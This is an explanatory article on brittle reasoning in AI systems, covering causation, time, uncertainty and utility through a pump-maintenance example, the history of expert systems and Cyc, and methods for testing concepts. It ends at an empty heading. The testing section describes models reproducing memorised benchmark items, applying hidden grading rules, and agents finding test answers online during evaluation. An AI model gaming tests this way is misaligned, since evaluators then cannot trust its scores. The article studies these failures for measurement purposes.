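# Brittle Reasoning About Causation, Time, Uncertainty and Utility in AI Systems

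## Four concepts inside one decision

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it performs well in familiar settings but does much worse after a change that should not matter, or one that a competent reasoner would handle. Much of the current work on brittleness concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason in steps. Many language models now serve as agents, which are AI systems that choose actions over several steps and observe the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent, so a bad choice may take effect before anyone reviews it.

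To choose well, an agent needs to have some grasp of what its actions would cause, keep its beliefs current as the world changes, judge how likely the possible outcomes are, and weigh how good or bad each would be. These tasks involve the concepts of causation, time, uncertainty and utility, respectively. A system can handle any one of these concepts in a textbook exercise and mishandle it in a setting that looks different.

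Uneven ability of this kind is common in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities of leading systems "jagged". As of February 2026, these systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Specific examples like these go out of date quickly, but the unevenness has lasted longer than most of them.

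### Brittleness, inability and random error

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a system is brittle. Suppose a test has 50 questions in familiar wording and the same 50 reworded, and three systems each score 50%. The first answers the 25 easier questions correctly in both wordings and misses the other 25 in both, because it lacks an ability. The second guesses, and would get a different half right if it took the test again. The third answers every familiar version correctly and every reworded version wrongly. Only the third system is brittle, and its overall score doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

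Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn part of this distinction into a measurement. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of the scores in two:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question, across wordings

The first term is large when some questions are too hard for the model, and the second is large when the model's answer to the same question flips between right and wrong as the question's surface changes. All the variance falls in the first term for the system that lacks an ability, and in the second for the brittle system. Guessing also makes answers flip between wordings, so the guesser adds random variation to the second term. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and could not remove this variation, so they treat the second term as an upper limit on brittleness.

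Even so, across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging type of word-level change (such as typos or stray spaces) cut accuracy by an average of about 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Both models now have successors, and GPT-5 would probably do better with more time to reason.

Running each task several times is the obvious way to deal with an agent that guesses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They measured robustness to rewording separately, as accuracy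 on paraphrased instructions divided by ordinary accuracy. Consistency was low across models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Most models handled faulty tools and altered data formats well, but they differed widely in how much paraphrasing affected their accuracy. With consistency this low, one failure on a reworded task is weak evidence of brittleness, because the same agent might have failed the original wording on another run.

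The definition also covers changes that ought to alter the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, some with impossible premises. The stronger models among the four tested handled rewording well, but all four did badly on the impossible questions, computing an answer instead of pointing out that there was none. These were older or smaller models, and only o4-mini was built for reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about today's best. It does show why stability alone is a poor standard, since a system that never changes its answer is perfectly stable even when the answer should change.

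Another difficulty is that changing a problem usually places new demands on the system. If a system reasons well about pumps and badly about insurance contracts, the cause may be its decision-making or its knowledge of insurance. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) raises this objection to most earlier studies of fragility because their variations also involved domain knowledge, multi-step reasoning or the handling of distractions, so it is hard to tell which of these failed.

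The word "sharply" also needs some care, because brittleness is probably best treated as a matter of degree. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argued that neural networks do not clearly fit the usual picture of a system that works well within certain bounds and poorly outside them. Their performance tended to fall off gradually, and even within bounds they failed far more often than critical systems are allowed to.

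A system faces unfamiliar settings when the situations it meets in use differ from those in its training, a difference called distribution shift. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine learning lacks the safety guarantees engineers can give for an aircraft, so a system may meet a scenario nobody foresaw and fail. Distribution shift is a harder problem for agents than for systems that only answer questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent's own actions change its environment, its tools' interfaces change over time, and its stored information about the world goes out of date.

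*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a formal opposite of brittleness. It treats an agent as a map from every possible shift to a policy (a way of acting), and calls the agent "robustly capable" if that policy maximises expected utility under each shift. Its example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the wind measurement changes so that the report wrongly shows no wind, a robustly capable agent stops relying on that measurement and answers from its general expectation of wind or from what the remaining measurements suggest.

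### The decision rule

Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule for choosing is short:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a), evidence up to now) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

All four concepts appear in it. Utility is U(o), a number expressing how good outcome o is. It may measure money, lives or anything else the decision is supposed to serve, and losses count as negative.

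Uncertainty enters through P. A belief here is the probability that a system gives to a claim. The system may state that probability, act on it or carry it in its internal activity, and these three probabilities can differ. Beliefs depend on what the believer knows. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a fair die that has been thrown. Alice sees a six, Bob learns only that the number is even, and Chris learns nothing. Alice should give the six a probability of 1, Bob 1/3 and Chris 1/6, and none of them is mistaken. The chapter also explains why an agent cannot simply assume the most likely outcome and act on that. An agent that assumed it would have no accident would not wear a seat belt, and one that assumed it would have an accident would stay at home, so neither would ever wear one.

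Time enters through the words "evidence up to now". A belief that was sound earlier can become wrong if it isn't updated as evidence arrives. The standard way to update is Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the new evidence. Before Bob hears anything, each face of the die has probability 1/6. The news that the number is even rules out three faces and fits the other three equally well, so those three rise to 1/3 each.

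The notation do(a) represents causation. It marks an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it rather than observing its value. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the example of patients who would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability that they are seriously ill. People who see doctors are ill more often than people who do not, so a visit is evidence of illness but does not cause it. An agent that plugs the observed frequency into the rule will make the same mistake as these patients and stay at home.

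The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out another reading of the rule, in which the probability of an outcome "if one acts" is the ordinary conditional probability that an observer would compute. Pearl holds that three decades of research on causal models have settled the matter in favour of do(a), though he acknowledges that philosophers still debate it. The practical case for do(a) is strong for an agent that learns from records of what other people did, because those people had reasons for their choices and those reasons affect the recorded data.

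No real system could follow the rule by brute calculation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, considers a robot with views on just 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. These have 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, and without simplifying assumptions the robot must store a probability and a utility for each. The textbook adds, as critics of the rule tend to miss, that the rule picks out which act to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. Habits and rules of thumb can lead to the right act with little effort, and since calculation takes time and effort, calculating is often the worse option. The ideal is still useful as a standard. Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) defended work on idealised decision theory on the grounds that even a theory nobody can implement directly helps people design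 and judge the shortcuts that real systems take.

### A pump with a warning

Suppose an agent looks after the pumps in a waterworks, and one of them shows a warning. If the pump keeps running, there is a 10% risk of a failure that costs 100. Stopping it costs 5 in lost output and removes the risk. The expected loss from running the pump is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so the agent should stop it.

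The 10% figure could come from Bayesian updating. Suppose 2% of pumps are about to fail at any time, and the warning comes on in 49% of those pumps and 9% of healthy ones. Out of 10,000 pumps, 200 are about to fail, and 98 of them show the warning. Of the 9,800 healthy pumps, 882 also show it. So 98 of the 980 warnings, or 10%, are genuine.

It also helps to know how high the risk must be before stopping pays. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general formula for a choice between acting and holding back:

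threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of wrongly holding back)

Stopping a healthy pump wastes 5. Leaving a pump running that then fails costs 95 more than stopping it would have. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when the risk of failure exceeds 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%, and the actual risk is 10%.

Now break one part of the decision at a time and leave the rest intact.

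An agent can get causation wrong by misreading the waterworks' records. Of the pumps that operators stopped last year, 20% failed, compared with only 2% of those they left running. The operators were stopping the faulty pumps, sometimes too late. An agent that treats these failure rates as the effects of stopping a pump or leaving it running will conclude that stopping a pump is dangerous, which is the same mistake Pearl's patients make.

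The agent's error about time is that it still relies on a reading taken before the warning, when the risk really was 2%.

For uncertainty, suppose the agent has the right evidence and has taken the warning into account, but is overconfident and puts the risk of failure at 1%, when 10% of pumps in this condition fail.

When the error is in utility, every probability is correct, but the agent sets the loss from a failure at 20, which is too low. Perhaps someone entered the cost of a replacement pump and left out the damage from a flooded basement.

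| Part that fails | What the agent works with | Expected loss, running | Expected loss, stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% risk, failure costs 100 | 10 | 5 | Stop |
| Causation | 2% risk if running, 20% if stopped | 2 | 25 | Run |
| Time | 2% risk, from an old reading | 2 | 5 | Run |
| Uncertainty | 1% risk, from overconfidence | 1 | 5 | Run |
| Utility | 10% risk, failure costs 20 | 2 | 5 | Run |

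Each error alone keeps the pump running, so an engineer who finds it still on can't tell from that which part failed. The repairs have little in common. A fresh reading corrects the stale belief but doesn't help the agent that sets the cost of failure at 20, which would not stop the pump until the risk passed 25%. The example doesn't show whether the four weaknesses have a common cause. Errors can also cancel. An agent that puts the risk at 1% and the cost of failure at 1,000 expects to lose 10 by running, so it correctly stops the pump despite making two serious mistakes.

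Both problems turn up in experiments. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested seventeen fast systems that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. In each situation, the systems chose the next action and separately answered questions about facts such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had every tested fact right. When a system got at least one fact wrong, its action was still correct 62% to 70% of the time. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of situations, the best result, and 85% of its errors came when it had the facts right.

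All 14 competent fast systems chose wrongly in the same 141 situations despite getting every tested fact right. Random error does not explain this, since chance would predict no such overlap. The fault may not always lie in how the systems choose, however, because the questions may have missed a fact that mattered. Li and colleagues therefore generated situations in which the tested facts were enough to determine the right action. In these situations, models that could read every fact, and could decide perfectly when given the facts alone, scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to do both from the raw record. Ordinary code that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so the weak point, at least for these models, was combining the facts into a decision.

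A pump agent could also fail in that way. It might believe the risk is 10%, assign a loss of 100 to failure, and still run the pump. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures by the expected value an agent loses compared with the best action under its own beliefs, which for the pump would be 10 − 5 = 5. Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it looked for a key and a door in a grid of cells. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its past choices. Letting the model reason before it acted reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though its internal activity then gave a less precise estimate of its position. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They note that their measurements alone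 do not identify the cause of each failure.

We can learn more by holding the evidence fixed and changing only the stakes, as Yamin and colleagues did with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. If an agent's estimate of the risk changes when only the stakes of a failure have changed, its belief is unstable. If the estimate stays the same but the choice falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the agent has misapplied the stakes. Before any special training, the small models made both errors on decisions no more complicated than the one about the pump.

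## How the diagnosis arose, from expert systems to language models

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued as early as 1958 that programs would need common sense. He later applied this argument to expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that imitated a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, usually by applying if-then rules that engineers had worked out with the specialist. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned for and usually did not recognise their own limits.

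### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics to doctors treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered questions about the patient's symptoms, the suspected bacteria and the laboratory results, and the program matched their answers against its rules. Within that field it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

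However, if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from the cholera long before the two weeks were up.

The decision rule from the previous section helps show what MYCIN lacked. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that the program did not predict what a treatment would do. It lacked causation, because a doctor could not ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin, which is a question about an intervention. It lacked time, because it did not represent the illness running its course while the antibiotic worked. McCarthy considered simultaneous processes like these a major unsolved problem for AI as a whole. MYCIN also lacked utility, because it could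 not represent death and so nothing in the program marked a dead patient as a bad result. The only concept it had in some form was uncertainty, which it measured for each diagnosis, but these measures were not probabilities and did not warn anyone that cholera was outside its field.

MYCIN could do well without these concepts because its rules came from doctors who had them. The doctors had already considered what the treatments would do, and the rules recorded only their choices. Such a rule works as long as the patient resembles the ones its author had in mind.

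The cholera case is only one example, and it comes from outside the field MYCIN was for. McCarthy accepted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. In the discussion printed at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's last part, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He said chess programs had none, but claimed that many other kinds of program would be useless without common sense.

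### The frame problem

McCarthy wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic, but this plan ran into the frame problem, which he and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. The problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose the logic for the waterworks includes the statement that switching off pump 3 stops pump 3. It does not follow that pump 4 keeps running or that the office lights stay on, so someone has to add those statements too. With 20 possible actions and 500 facts about the plant, that could take nearly 20 × 500 = 10,000 statements, almost all of them about facts that stay the same.

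People assume by default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic cannot accommodate defaults, because adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. *Common Sense Reasoning* illustrates the problem with a man who owns a car. You conclude that you can ask him for a ride, drop the idea when you learn that the car is at the mechanic's, and return to it when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Circumscription, McCarthy's technique for handling such cases, assumes that there are as few exceptions as the known facts allow.

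In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this could go wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at a man. In the sensible prediction, the man's death is the only exception to the rule that things stay the same. Another prediction also has just one exception, that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man lives, so counting exceptions gives no reason to prefer the first. People prefer it because firing a loaded gun causes death and waiting does not unload a gun.

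Ray Reiter offered a solution for many cases in 1991. Each fact gets one statement, under which the fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. The waterworks would then need about 500 statements instead of 10,000. However, the designer must know every action that could change each fact. The method does not account for a pump that wears out with nobody touching it unless the designer included wear as an event.

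### Cyc

McCarthy thought that researchers still lacked good ways to represent change and action. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum instead attributed brittleness to programs knowing too little, and considered the methods of reasoning good enough.

In their account, an expert system performs well until a problem falls outside its knowledge, and then it fails abruptly. (Lohn's later work on neural networks found a more gradual decline.) People have limits too, but their performance declines more gradually because they can use general knowledge or an analogy from another field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look for breaks as if it were plumbing, or switch it off and on a few times. A program for diagnosing skin diseases has no such alternatives, so it might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

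In another of their examples, which comes closer to a missing concept, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people can work out that the machine will still take large parts but that small ones may fall through. A typical scheduling program could not, because its builders had stored only the details that scheduling normally requires. Lenat and Feigenbaum suspected that builders handled time and belief in the same way, using a simple data structure so that the program did not need to reason about either in general.

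Their remedy was Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge that Lenat's team had begun writing by hand in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), which set out the plan, quoted McCarthy's passage on brittleness near the start. The team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed readers already knew. *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you cannot remember events that have not happened yet.

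Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that a store of under a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that building it would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Cyc would then learn mostly by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. The building went roughly to plan. By 1995 the team had written about a million axioms in around 100 person-years, although an axiom is a smaller unit than the entries in the forecast. But the learning did not go as forecast. In 2016, when a company was starting to sell the system, Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Seven years later, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions, and people were still checking each new axiom by hand.

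Cyc's way of reasoning also changed from what its designers first imagined. Its language can express statements about other statements and beliefs about other people's beliefs, and in principle a general theorem prover could work out whatever follows from them. But Lenat and Marcus report that more than a million consecutive queries that called on the prover timed out, so the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc now uses over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as ones for quadratic equations and for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, its engineers ask human experts how they avoid the long chain of reasoning and often write another module, much as people built the original expert systems.

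Cyc has explicit ways to handle time and uncertainty. A statement can belong to a context, such as the years in which it was true, and most rules are true only by default. But a default isn't a probability, and Lenat and Marcus admit that a long chain of steps that are each usually true can end in an error. If each of ten steps independently holds 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An agent deciding whether to stop a pump would need the probability that the whole chain holds.

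Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also blames the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls its reception elsewhere lukewarm and suggests this may be because it was closed. The project's history is strong evidence against writing common sense down by hand, but weaker evidence about whether designers should build in a few basic concepts, partly because the secrecy left little public data on how Cyc handled unfamiliar problems.

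### Time, space and causality

By 2019 most of the systems under criticism learned from data, and critics made a similar complaint about them. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called for systems that "innately grasp" time, space and causality. They wanted a framework into which a system could fit the facts it learned, which would require much less built-in knowledge than Cyc's millions of facts.

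To show that the framework was missing, they searched Google for "Did George Washington own a computer?" Answering requires only knowing when Washington lived and when the computer was invented, but none of the first ten results gave the answer. For causality, they used the example of a cheese grater. A young child seeing one for the first time can work out what the sharp holes are for, but they argued that no existing AI could properly understand how an object's shape relates to its function. They extended the argument to utility, saying that a machine that calculates only correlations cannot have a concept of harm.

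Today's language models can answer the Washington question, though nobody built a concept of time into them. This counts against the idea that such answers depend on innate concepts, but a model may compare these dates correctly and still treat its own outdated information as current. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus gave newer examples, including one in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether such an exchange reflects brittleness or random error.

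Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automated systems share control, examined the problem in systems whose failure can kill. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) emphasized uncertainty. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill and stopping at a red light follows a rule, and machines can handle many tasks of both kinds. In unfamiliar conditions, a driver has to rely on knowledge and judgement instead. Cummings argued that systems that learn patterns from data are weakest in those conditions.

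Elias Bareinboim, who directs a laboratory for causal AI at Columbia University, puts causation at the centre. The abstract of his 2025 keynote, in AUAI's *Keynote Speakers* (AUAI is the Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), disputes the view that highly general AI is close. It lists five abilities that an intelligent system should have:

- reasoning about causes and giving explanations
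- making precise decisions from few examples
- generalising when conditions change
- generating and simulating in a causally consistent way
- learning which variables exist and how they influence one another

On this view, weak decisions and poor generalisation result largely from a lack of causal understanding. The abstract states this thesis but reports no experiment. Cummings could describe many of the same failures as poor handling of uncertainty, so although the critics agree that something basic is missing, they may not mean the same thing.

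### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay published about six months before Marcus and Davis's article. Sutton argued that general methods which make use of growing computation, above all search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a computer defeated the world chess champion mainly through massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and Go and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton wrote that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but then stopped helping and got in the way of methods that could make use of more computation. He thought designers should let systems discover ways of thinking about things such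 as space and objects, rather than build in simple ones.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had already rejected this idea, listing "if only our neural net were big enough" among the field's wishful thoughts. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, which enough extra speed could solve without more knowledge. Their examples included beating all humans at chess and understanding spoken words in real time, two of the successes Sutton later cited. His evidence from those two fields is therefore compatible with their position. Language models are harder to reconcile with it, because they learned to deal with an enormous range of subjects without anyone writing the knowledge down.

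Built-in knowledge can still make a program cheap to run. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested a program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. The program searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The best learned systems now score far higher, so the result is stronger evidence of the approach's low cost than of its potential. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic programs.

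Both sides can accept that a good decision-maker needs concepts of causation, time, uncertainty and utility. They disagree about where those concepts come from, so they make different predictions.

| What to observe | If designers must build the concepts in | If general learning is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models with broader training | Scores rise on familiar problems, but a large gap remains on changed versions | The gap shrinks without anyone specifying the concepts |
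| Adding an explicit model of causes or time | It helps on unfamiliar problems, and the advantage lasts as models improve | It helps weaker models, and the advantage fades |
| Fixing one published failure | The same error returns in a new setting | Fixes increasingly carry over to new settings |

A single result from a current model is weak evidence either way. After a failure, Sutton's side can expect the next model to do better, and a success shows little if the model may have seen something similar in training. It is more informative to track how the gap in performance between familiar and altered problems changes across generations of models.

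Some results will be harder to assign to one side. Suppose engineers train a model on thousands of decisions in which only the stakes vary, and the model then weighs stakes correctly in fields that the training left out. The engineers chose the concept, but the model learned it by a general method, and nothing in its design represents utility. This would be evidence against the need for innate concepts, but it wouldn't show whether the model would have learned to weigh stakes without the engineers' help.

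## How to test whether a system has a concept or only its familiar cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A system that scores 95% on a benchmark about causation may have a good grasp of causation, but it may instead have seen the questions in training or learned patterns in how the questions were written. Researchers need other tests to distinguish these explanations, because each could produce the same score.

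### What a single score hides

A system can get a high score without having the concept if the test questions were in its training data, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how this usually happens. Text collected from the web may include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and some developers add the questions to the training data on purpose. Filters that remove exact copies can still miss paraphrases.

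*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports evidence that models have memorized test questions and answers. The experiment gave four base models (language models without the later training to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of this text was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

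Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of those questions without the leak. Such a large change in rank may also be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each question's published wording with a paraphrase. A model that has the skill does equally well on both, so a better result on the published wording is a sign of memorisation.

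Leading models show signs of memorisation too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could supply a missing wrong option in multiple-choice questions. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a correct guess suggests the model has memorised it. All three models guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They also guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

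Patterns in the questions can also reveal the right answer. Suppose that in a test on causation, every question containing the word "correlated" has the answer "no". A system that has learned only this pattern will get all those questions right. An agent with web access may not even need to learn a pattern, since *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that find the answers online during the test.

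A model's average score can stay the same even when its answers change with the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reworded questions from four benchmarks to 13 models, all older or smaller than today's best. They turned off random sampling so that any differences would come from the wording. A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, answered 16.9% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Its score was the same when they took its most frequent result across all the wordings of each question, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. But the result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed for 23% of the questions.

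### Variation tests

A variation test changes a problem in a controlled way and checks whether the answer changes exactly when it should. In the pump example from the first section, the warning means a 10% risk of a failure costing 100. Stopping the pump costs 5, which is less than the expected loss of 10, so the agent should stop it.

Once the agent correctly chooses to stop the pump, the tester changes something irrelevant, such as renaming pump 3 to pump 7, listing the costs before the risk, or rewording the whole problem. The correct answer is still to stop. If the agent repeatedly chooses to keep the pump running after such a change, it was relying on something other than the risk and the costs.

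An agent that always stops the pump would pass all of these tests, so the tester also makes edits that should change the answer, preferably while keeping most of the text the same.

| Concept | Original problem | Changed problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Vibration is wearing out a bearing. Would damping the vibration slow the wear? | The worn bearing is causing the vibration, which does no damage itself | Changes from yes to no |
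| Time | An engineer replaced the faulty part on Monday, and the warning came on on Tuesday | The warning came on on Monday, and the engineer replaced the part on Tuesday | Changes from stop to run |
| Uncertainty | The warning comes on in 49% of failing pumps and 9% of healthy ones | It comes on in 49% of both | Changes from stop to run |
| Utility | Stopping the pump costs 5 | Stopping the pump costs 15 | Changes from stop to run |

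In the uncertainty example, the changed warning carries no information, so the risk stays at 2%, the rate for any pump. In the utility example, stopping now is better only if the risk exceeds 15 / (15 + 85) = 15%, and the risk is still 10%.

The tester should give credit for a pair only if both answers are right. On the three pairs about stopping the pump, an agent that always stops it gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. An agent that tosses a coin gets a quarter of the pairs on average.

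MaxxBench applies a similar method to programming by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could come from the changed tasks being harder. Giving the old answer to a changed problem is stronger evidence that a system has only its familiar cases, because difficulty alone would not explain that mistake. Kimi K3.1's output sometimes included marking rules from another benchmark's hidden tests that it could not have inferred from the task. When two researchers, Schaeffer and Räuker, edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one.

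Testers can also check, without knowing the right answer, whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. An agent that gives a 10% probability that the pump will fail should give a 90% probability that it won't. If it also accepts the stated costs, it should choose to stop.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied this idea to written reasoning. The researchers recorded a model's reasoning and answer, then ran the model again with a flawed argument for a different answer inserted at the start of its reasoning. To pass, the model's reasoning and answer had to agree in both runs, unless it explained why it had changed its mind, and the inserted argument had to have some effect. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because parts of their output contradicted each other. Under this definition, a model also fails if it spots the flaw and returns to its original answer,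 though a good reasoner would arguably do the same. Passing the test doesn't make an answer right, since an agent can be consistently wrong about the risk.

### The arithmetic of ten versions

Suppose each question has ten equivalent versions, and a system answers 95% of the individual versions correctly. The share of questions it gets right in all ten versions depends on how its errors are distributed across the questions.

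| Where the errors fall | Single questions right | Right in all ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| On whole questions, so that all ten versions are right or all ten are wrong | 95% | 95% |
| On a shaky fifth of the questions, where each version has a 75% chance of being right | 95% | 81% |
| Independently, with a 5% chance of error on every version | 95% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| On one type of wording, which the system gets wrong half the time | 95% | 50% |

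At 95%, rewording makes no difference. The system may lack some knowledge, or the marking scheme may be wrong about the questions it fails. At 60%, errors are equally likely on every question, and repeated runs of the same wording can show whether they are random.

A result between the two means that errors cluster on some questions but do not cover them completely. A system could score close to 80% because a fifth of the questions are shaky, as in the table, or 79% because 3% of the questions are beyond it and it slips at random on 2% of the versions of the rest (0.97 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.79). Counting the failed versions of each question helps to separate these explanations. The system typically fails two or three versions of a shaky question, usually only one version of a question where it slips at random, and all ten versions of a question that is beyond it.

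A score below 60% suggests that particular wordings cause errors. For example, the system might fail only when the prompt mentions the costs before the risk.

The results from Faghih and colleagues allow a similar calculation for a real model. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% across different wordings of GSM8K questions, but gave conflicting results on 15% of the questions. It therefore got every wording right on at most 85% of the questions, and on at least about 75%, because the conflicting questions can have added at most 15 points to the average. If it had got each question either right in every wording or wrong in every wording, the figure would have been 89.7%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

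### False alarms

Faults in the test compound, as faults in the system do. Suppose the original question is sound but each of nine rewordings has a 4% chance of changing the right answer without anyone noticing. A flawless system would then appear to pass all ten versions of only 0.96⁹ ≈ 69% of the questions. This worry is realistic. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and agreement that both questions had the same meaning ranged from 92% to 98% across the benchmarks. Stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

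Some questions have no clear answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 older models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, which can decide legal cases. Each scenario came in nine versions. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible verdicts at least once. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a legal opinion from such a model. But people can also disagree about what a word covers, so some of the inconsistency may not come from poor reasoning.

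Limits on output can also make a model seem to lack a concept it has. A model that runs out of space before answering usually scores zero, even if its reasoning was sound. Han and colleagues excluded such cases. Excluding them is fairer to the model but can make a test too easy if the hardest questions tend to produce the longest answers, so it is best to report scores both with and without them. Similarly, a model without a calculator may fail a probability question because of the arithmetic, but giving it web access might let it look up the answer.

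### ARC-AGI-3

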